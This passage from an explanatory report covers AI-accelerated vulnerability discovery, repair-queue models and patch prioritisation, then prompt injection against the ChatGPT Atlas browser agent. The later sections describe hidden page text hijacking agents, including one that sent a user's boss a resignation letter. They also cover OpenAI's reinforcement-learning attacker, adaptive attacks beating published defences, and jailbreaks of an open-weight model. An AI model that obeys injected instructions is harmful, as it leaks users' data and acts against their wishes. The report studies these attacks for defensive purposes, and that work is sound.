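Several parts of the policy reduce this danger. Anthropic will negotiate a different schedule for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a shared technical standard. The deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner findings that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic also includes a patch or temporary protection with its reports where it can, and agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Some of the gap between the 6,009 valid findings and the 5,087 reported ones may therefore be deliberate.

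### How long the head start lasts

Glasswing's advantage lasts until attackers can get a comparable model. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on.

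The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. That estimate is for the newer GLM-5.3, so it does not show that AISI was wrong in July.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. AISI and CAISI jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

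GLM-5.3 seems to have closed most of that gap with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's September tests, it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference that small could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the model also refused no requests in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

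Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August, so the head start in exploit-writing lasted less than five months. It was useful only to organisations that could act in that time. If the search and the review each take a month and maintainers use the full 90 days, the five months are over before users start to install the fix. In early September, Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 fixes. Mozilla, which had its own harness and more than 100 people working on repairs, benefited far more.

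### Should the strongest models be restricted?

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time and lets the developer monitor its use, ban abusive users or withdraw it altogether. AISI points out that releasing the weights removes these options permanently, because anyone can keep a copy and strip out its safeguards. Even Z.ai accepted part of this argument. Axios reported that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

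The main drawback is that a private company chooses which defenders get help. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a small, closed circle can limit who benefits and leave everyone else dependent on the developer's choices. Outsiders also can't check how many false reports the model produces or whether it merely moves work to maintainers. Pesoli and colleagues prefer wide access for verified defenders, with monitoring. The hospital's software supplier might pass verification but probably wouldn't have been chosen for one of Glasswing's first 50 places.

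Other critics think restriction achieves little. The security company AISLE said in June that its system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests, though it was promoting a competing product. A Lawfare column calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their systems. Open-weight models can also help defenders who have little money. AISI estimates that one long attack run cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress.

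Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but it isn't very reassuring, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used (Hugging Face couldn't in July), and the NCSC later reported more attacks that used cheap open-weight models.

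A short restriction on access is easier to justify than a permanent one, since comparable models will arrive anyway. Its value depends on giving access to people who can repair widely used software and helping them do it.

### When the repair queue overflows

More searching can leave so many known flaws unrepaired because reports can arrive faster than a project can fix them. In a hypothetical example, a software project receives 10 valid reports a month and can fix 40. If AI increases discovery fourfold, the project can just keep up, but a tenfold increase brings 100 reports a month and the backlog grows by 60 a month.

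Faghani gives a general formula for this limit. Discovery can increase by a factor of up to

*k* = *μ* / (*θαAqU*)

before the queue starts to grow. Here *μ* is the number of flaws the project can fix each month, *U* is the number of hidden flaws, and *θ* is the share of finds that need repair. The other three terms are the search effort (*α*), the amount of exposed software (*A*) and the quality of the search (*q*). Multiplied together, they give the share of hidden flaws that searchers find each month. If a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, searchers find 1% of them a month and every find needs repair, the bottom of the fraction is 10 and *k* = 40/10 = 4.

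Strictly speaking, the discovery rate has to stay below this limit, because reports come in bursts. A project with no spare capacity falls behind in a busy month, and it can't use the idle time from an earlier quiet month to catch up.

The queue does not grow by 60 a month for ever, because the pool of hidden flaws shrinks. At tenfold discovery, searchers find 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If developers add no new ones, the queue develops like this:

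| Month | New reports | Reports waiting at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 59 | 229 |
| 9 | 43 | 253 |
| 12 | 31 | 238 |
| 18 | 17 | 130 |
| 23 | 10 | 0 |

The project needs almost two years to recover, even though incoming reports exceed its capacity for only nine months. At the peak, a new report at the back of the queue waits more than six months, so a 30-day deadline would expire long before anyone reached the report.

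New code can prevent the recovery. If developers add 50 flaws a month, reports eventually settle at about 50 a month and the queue keeps growing by 10 a month. The speed of the search determines the size of the first surge, but in the long run the queue shrinks only if the project can fix flaws faster than it creates them.

Faghani adds two reasons why a long queue can be worse than its length suggests. Staff who have too many reports get worse at recognising the urgent ones, and attackers may write exploits faster. If a repair takes 45 days, users who install it at once are safe from an exploit that takes 60 days to write, but they are exposed for 39 days if AI cuts that time to six.

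### Segmentation or faster repair?

When repairs cannot keep up, an organisation can try to limit what an intruder reaches. Faghani claims that in a network where a few hubs connect to many other systems, segmentation can limit an intrusion's spread more than faster repair alone. Faghani tests this by simulating 260 systems with an eightfold increase in flaw discovery. One version doubles repair capacity, another weakens the connections between systems by 60%, and a third does both.

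| Defence | Unrepaired flaws per system | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

*Risk* is the share of the network an intruder has compromised by the end, weighted by each system's importance. The results contradict the claim. Doubling repair capacity left much less risk than segmentation did, and it also limited the intrusion's spread more. Adding segmentation to faster repair helped only slightly, and even with both, the intruder compromised most of the network.

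Repair does better in this model because fewer open flaws make each system harder to break into, both from outside and from a neighbouring system. Segmentation affects only movement between systems.

But the simulation also understates the value of segmentation. In its equation, a system's chance of being compromised can only rise, so defenders never detect and remove an intruder. A barrier's main benefit is giving them time to do that, as in the earlier example where the hospital saved its patient records despite a three-hour response. The comparison also leaves out cost. Doubling repair capacity might require twice as many engineers, while adding a firewall rule might take an afternoon.

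Faghani assumed the network, the rate of discovery, the strength of the connections and the effect of unrepaired flaws on an intruder's movement, rather than measuring them in a real organisation, and describes the results as qualitative. The results are a reason not to treat segmentation as a substitute for repair, but a hospital can't use them to decide how to divide its budget.

### When both sides use AI

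Defenders might hope that AI will speed up repairs as much as it speeds up attacks. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, April 2026) examines this by modelling flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when someone patches or exploits it. In the model, successful exploits increase with the number of open flaws, while patching capacity is fixed. The paper then models a fourfold speedup from AI.

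| Who uses AI | New flaws | Patching capacity | Open flaws, relative to a reference level | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2.5 | 42% | 2.06 |
| Both sides | 20 | 10 | 42% | 8.24 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 81% | 13.23 |

When both sides use AI, the expected number of open flaws stays the same, but everything happens four times as fast, so there are four times as many exploits in the same period. A defender who looked only at the backlog would not see that anything had got worse. When only attackers use AI, the backlog nearly doubles and exploits increase more than sixfold.

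These inputs are illustrative, and the published results don't quite add up. In the last row, 20 flaws arrive in each period but patches and exploits together remove fewer than 16, which is impossible if the backlog is steady. Balancing the numbers would give 17.5 exploits, so the conclusion that one-sided AI is much worse still holds. The model also assumes that AI multiplies the number of new flaws by four in both cases, and that a flaw disappears after its first exploit, although attackers can keep using a flaw until somebody patches it.

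The study also uses real data on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. Repair times varied enormously, and very long delays were common enough to make the average a poor guide. In simulations based on these data, moving repair effort to the periods when flaws piled up cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without increasing the total budget. This result is more encouraging for a company that can reassign engineers than for a project with one volunteer.

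*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in October, dropped the assumption that a flaw disappears once somebody exploits it. In its model, each flaw attracts a growing number of attackers until defenders find and patch it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defenders' rate of discovery and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which flaws arrive).

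| | No AI | AI doubles both sides' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the crowd | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders' rate of discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

Doubling both sides' abilities helps the attackers more in this example. The crowd's net growth more than triples, because attackers attract newcomers twice as fast but leave at the same rate as before. That growth now outpaces the defenders' discovery of flaws, and their large surplus of patching capacity doesn't help with flaws they haven't found.

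The average is infinite only if the crowd of attackers can grow without limit, which real crowds can't. When the researchers let attackers lose interest over time, the average was no longer infinite. The more useful result is that, for a fixed budget, defenders do best when they find flaws at the same rate as their spare capacity to patch them. Glasswing's open-source work is far from that balance because it finds flaws much faster than they can be fixed. A small company that has never searched its own code may have the opposite problem.

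### Who gains from cheap discovery

Pesoli and colleagues argue, against gloomier forecasts, that making flaws easier to find mainly helps defenders, provided that validation and repair keep pace. An attacker needs something that works reliably against a real target, while a defender can use almost everything a model produces, including a crash that no attacker could exploit, a test or a small improvement to old code. The owners of a program also have its full set of tests, know how people use it and have the authority to change it, so one search can lead them to fix the same mistake in hundreds of files.

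Their condition is hard for volunteers to meet, so they want the organisation that finds a flaw to pay for checking it and preparing the repair. That organisation would send the maintainer a *review package* containing the patch, an explanation of how an attacker could use the flaw, a regression test and a warning about anything the patch might break.

As an invented example, suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month, each raw report takes two hours to check, a quarter of reports are valid, and each repair takes six hours. Each finished fix takes 14 hours, eight to check four reports and six to make the repair, so the maintainer completes fewer than three a month. If a good review package takes three hours to approve, the same maintainer can complete 13. Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose judging these programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, not by the number of flaws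 found.

The results so far fit their argument. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though these may include many minor ones. Both organisations control their code and pay people to work on it. In open-source projects that depend on outside maintainers, Anthropic can confirm only 629 fixes. Easier discovery has helped defenders who could already fix what was found, but has left many others with a longer list of known problems.

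### Choosing what to fix first

A project that can fix 40 flaws a month and receives 100 reports has to choose which to fix first. It can rank them by severity score, but that score measures how bad a flaw could be in general, not whether an attacker can reach it in a particular organisation. Faghani recommends also considering whether an exploit exists, how important the system is, what protects it and how many other systems an intruder could reach from there.

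*Exposure* means that an attacker can send something to the flawed code, for example because it handles uploads from the internet. An *attack path* is a series of steps from somewhere the attacker can start to something worth protecting. For each flaw, the hospital can ask whether the vulnerable feature is switched on, who can connect to it, which accounts an intruder would gain and where those accounts work. A rough ranking then follows from

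*p* × *L* / *h*,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker uses the flaw if the hospital leaves it for another month, *L* is the loss that would follow and *h* is the number of hours the repair takes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Problem | Severity score | *p* | *L* | *h* | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old password that links the portal to patient records | 4.0 | 2% | $2 million | 1 | $40,000 |
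| Flaw in the portal's upload library | 7.5 | 5% | $1 million | 20 | $2,500 |
| Flaw in a payroll program that three office computers can reach | 9.8 | 0.2% | $1 million | 10 | $200 |
| Flaw in an image tool that nobody runs | 9.8 | 0.01% | $1 million | 1 | $100 |

Ranking the flaws by severity alone would put the password last, even though changing it takes an hour and blocks a route to the patient records. The hospital should still deal with the image tool eventually, and the quickest way is to uninstall it.

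The probabilities are guesses, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. A low estimate based on human attackers may already be out of date, as Microsoft's ratings were in Anthropic's Windows experiment. The formula also scores each flaw separately, so it can greatly understate the danger of two flaws together. The password, for example, is useful only to someone who has already taken over the portal.

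Attack paths also change. If a technician temporarily connects the payroll program to the internet, its flaw becomes urgent, even though the code and severity score are the same. The hospital therefore has to recalculate the ranking after every significant change to its network. Red-team agents can help by trying the suspected paths, which is often more reliable than relying on a diagram of how the network should work.

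## ChatGPT Atlas: repeated red-teaming of an AI browser agent

AI agents that read web pages and emails are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text where an agent will read it and the agent takes the text as an instruction. No patch removes this weakness, whereas every flaw in the repair queues described so far could be fixed if somebody had the time.

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an *agent mode* in which an AI model reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often on sites where the user is logged in. To make this mode harder to hijack, OpenAI continuously red-teams it by having one model attack another.

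### Text that an agent obeys

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe. The cook who wrote the page has added a line asking any AI that reads it to mention penguins, and the agent ends its summary with a fact about penguins. This is harmless, but a stranger has changed what the agent does. If the agent can also open the user's email, an attacker might get it to forward a tax return in the same way.

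A programmer could fix the hospital's upload library by adding one missing check, but an AI agent has no equivalent line of code to correct. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and whether it follows a given sentence depends on billions of numbers set during training. Developers can mark where the page begins, but they still have to train the model to act on that mark. They also can't forbid it to follow all instructions on a page, because a user who says "fill in this form the way the clinic's email explains" wants it to follow the instructions in the email.

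OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and concedes that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Experts quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) call the risk "a feature not a bug".

A browser agent is especially exposed because any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain an injection, as Anthropic points out. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, which is one of the web's oldest forms of segmentation, but an agent can undo it. University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026, and in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent expose data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The agent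 can connect separate sites much as the shared account at Hugging Face connected clusters that were supposed to be separate.

### The attacking model

Users were already posting successful injections when Atlas came out in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. In December, OpenAI described how it searches for such attacks itself. The process resembles the red-team cycle outlined for the hospital, except that the repair is mostly more training:

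1. **Train an attacker.** OpenAI trains a language model to write injections by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Success means getting the browser agent to complete a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.
2. **Simulate.** Before settling on an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond. The attacker gets back the agent's full reasoning and actions, revises the draft and tries again, several times over.
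3. **Find new kinds of attack.** The attacker found a class of injections that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.
4. **Retrain the agent.** OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the injections, concentrating on those that currently work. By 22 December it had given the retrained model to all Atlas users.
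5. **Change the surroundings.** The records of successful attacks also show where to improve monitoring, the safety instructions that the agent receives, and other software around it.
6. **Repeat.** The attacker searches for ways past the new defences. OpenAI can also feed in techniques that it sees real attackers using.

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning to learn why an attempt failed. This advantage should last longer than Mozilla's early access to a strong model, which was valuable only until attackers had a comparable one. OpenAI's attacker also improves whenever OpenAI builds it from a better model.

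But OpenAI didn't report how often the attacks worked before and after retraining, how many attempts each success took, or whether a newly trained attacker could beat the retrained agent. It also didn't report how often the retrained agent ignores instructions it should follow. The account is good evidence that the attacker finds real problems, but it gives almost no indication of how much safer Atlas became.

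Outsiders could still trick Atlas six months later. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. All six tools tested leaked data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). The December retraining had therefore not made the agent generally resistant to deception, though it may have stopped many other attacks.

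### A code fix and a trained defence

When the maintainer of the hospital's library adds the missing length check, the program rejects every oversized file that reaches the check, and will keep doing so unless somebody changes the code. A patch can miss a route, as React's did, but once developers know about that route, they can close it with a precise fix.

Retraining only makes the agent less likely to obey injected instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection works on 40% of attempts before retraining and 2% afterwards. An attacker who emails it to 1,000 people who use the agent can expect to steal data from about 20 of them instead of 400.

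It also makes the repair harder to test. As when retesting a network, a few failed attacks are weak evidence that the repair worked, because an agent that falls for an attack 2% of the time has about a 67% chance of resisting it 20 times in a row. A permanent test set for an agent therefore has to record a success rate for each attack, not just a pass or a failure. The 2% rate also applies only to that injection, and a differently worded one might still work 40% of the time.

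### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A *static* test uses a fixed list of known attacks, while an *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

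The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help the attack succeed. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI does. The third repeatedly alters the most promising attempts and keeps the best. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

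Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives one example of each type.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it and not obey it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen incoming text | 71% |
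| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions | 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attacks against MetaSecAlign had succeeded only 2% of the time on a static test, so a company that relied on that test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The attackers had large computing budgets and, in some cases, could see how strongly a filter rated each attempt as suspicious. Few criminals would have that information, so the rates show that the defences can be beaten but don't measure how often they would fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

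MetaSecAlign's failure doesn't mean that Atlas's training would fail in the same way. In research on image-recognition systems, training gave meaningful protection only if the attacks kept adapting to the model during training, and OpenAI's cycle comes much closer to that than training on a fixed collection of attacks does. But even in that research, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. People may also think of attacks that a program misses. On a selected group of tests, the human contestants together succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, which is a good reason to keep human red-teamers in the cycle.

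### How agents did in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

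Even at the 0.5% rate, contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. But they knew more than most real attackers, because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause.

The models in that contest are now old, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has more recent figures for coding agents. The security company Gray Swan tested the agents with an automated attacker, then with a stronger version that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both rounds used the same models and 40 scenarios, and the attacker got 200 attempts at each scenario.

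| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 had looked quite safe until the attacker improved. Firefox's record was similar, because the results of one model's search were little help in predicting what the next model would find.

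The screening in the last column inspects text before the agent acts on it. It helped a lot, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test.

Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's safeguards against hacking had passed about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The safeguards against hacking had therefore increased the risk of injection, which testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed.

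The browser results look much better. Injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. But the attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so this is closer to a static test, which Anthropic warns can give false confidence. Tests of agents that control a computer's screen and mouse provide stronger evidence of progress. In those tests, an attacker trained on the test cases succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1.

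Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But *FrontierBreach*, a test from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single injection worked 17.8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the figure would have passed 98% by the 20th attempt. It was lower probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so a single average doesn't show where an agent most needs protection.

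### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

An organisation that assumes breach expects some prompt injections to succeed. Developers cannot write code that stops a model from following injected instructions, but they can restrict what it is able to do when this happens.

**Limiting access** is least privilege applied to an agent. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't require them. For tasks that do, the user can log in to only the necessary sites. OpenAI also advises against broad requests, such as telling the agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for a prompt injection to influence the agent.

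**Confirmation** means that a person approves consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should show the exact recipient and message, because an agent that has been tricked may misdescribe what it is doing. People who get too many requests approve them without reading, so confirmation is best saved for actions that are hard to undo.

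**Separating untrusted text from authority** requires a different design. One model plans the task using only the user's request. Another reads the web page or email but has no tools and can return only a limited kind of answer, such as a date. An injection can make the reading model return the wrong date, but can't make it send an email. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because some attacks worked on many models with only tiny changes, which suggests the weakness is not specific to one developer's training.

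**Reversible actions** leave time to correct a mistake. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, move a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, and make a booking that staff can cancel within a day.

### One malicious referral letter

Suppose a clerk at the hospital asks an agent to read 40 referral letters and enter appointments in a calendar. An attacker has hidden text in one letter telling the agent to send the patient list to an outside address and cancel next week's appointments. The injection succeeds, and the agent tries to do both.

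The agent can't send the list because its account can open only that day's letters and the calendar, and the network blocks its connections elsewhere. It can cancel appointments, but software allows only two cancellations without approval. The clerk sees a request to cancel 60 more, refuses it and stops the agent. The calendar keeps old entries and waits an hour before notifying patients, so the clerk restores the two appointments before either patient hears about the change. Checking the agent's other entries takes half an hour. With full access to the hospital's records and email, the same agent could have caused a major data breach.

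These limits work less well against an injection that triggers an action the agent normally takes. If the hidden text had told the agent to book an urgent patient as routine, no limit on access or cancellations would have stopped it. Many of the harmful actions in the 2026 contest were like this, such as marking an email about an important deadline as read. The hospital could have software compare each booking with the urgency that the referring doctor selected on a form, or have a clerk check every letter that the agent considers routine.

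All of this makes the agent less useful. It can't look up a patient's history, reply to the doctor or rearrange a full clinic by itself. Logged-out mode in Atlas likewise rules out many of the tasks people want an agent for, such as dealing with their email.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted agent saves the clerk three minutes a letter, or two hours a day, and that the limits and checks reduce that saving by one minute a letter. Over 250 working days, the hospital loses about 167 hours, worth $5,000 at $30 an hour. If a breach would cost $1 million, the restrictions are worthwhile when they lower the yearly chance of one by more than half a percentage point. They probably do that for an agent that reads letters from strangers. The hospital could reasonably skip most of the checks for an agent that reads only its own canteen menus and has no access to anything else.
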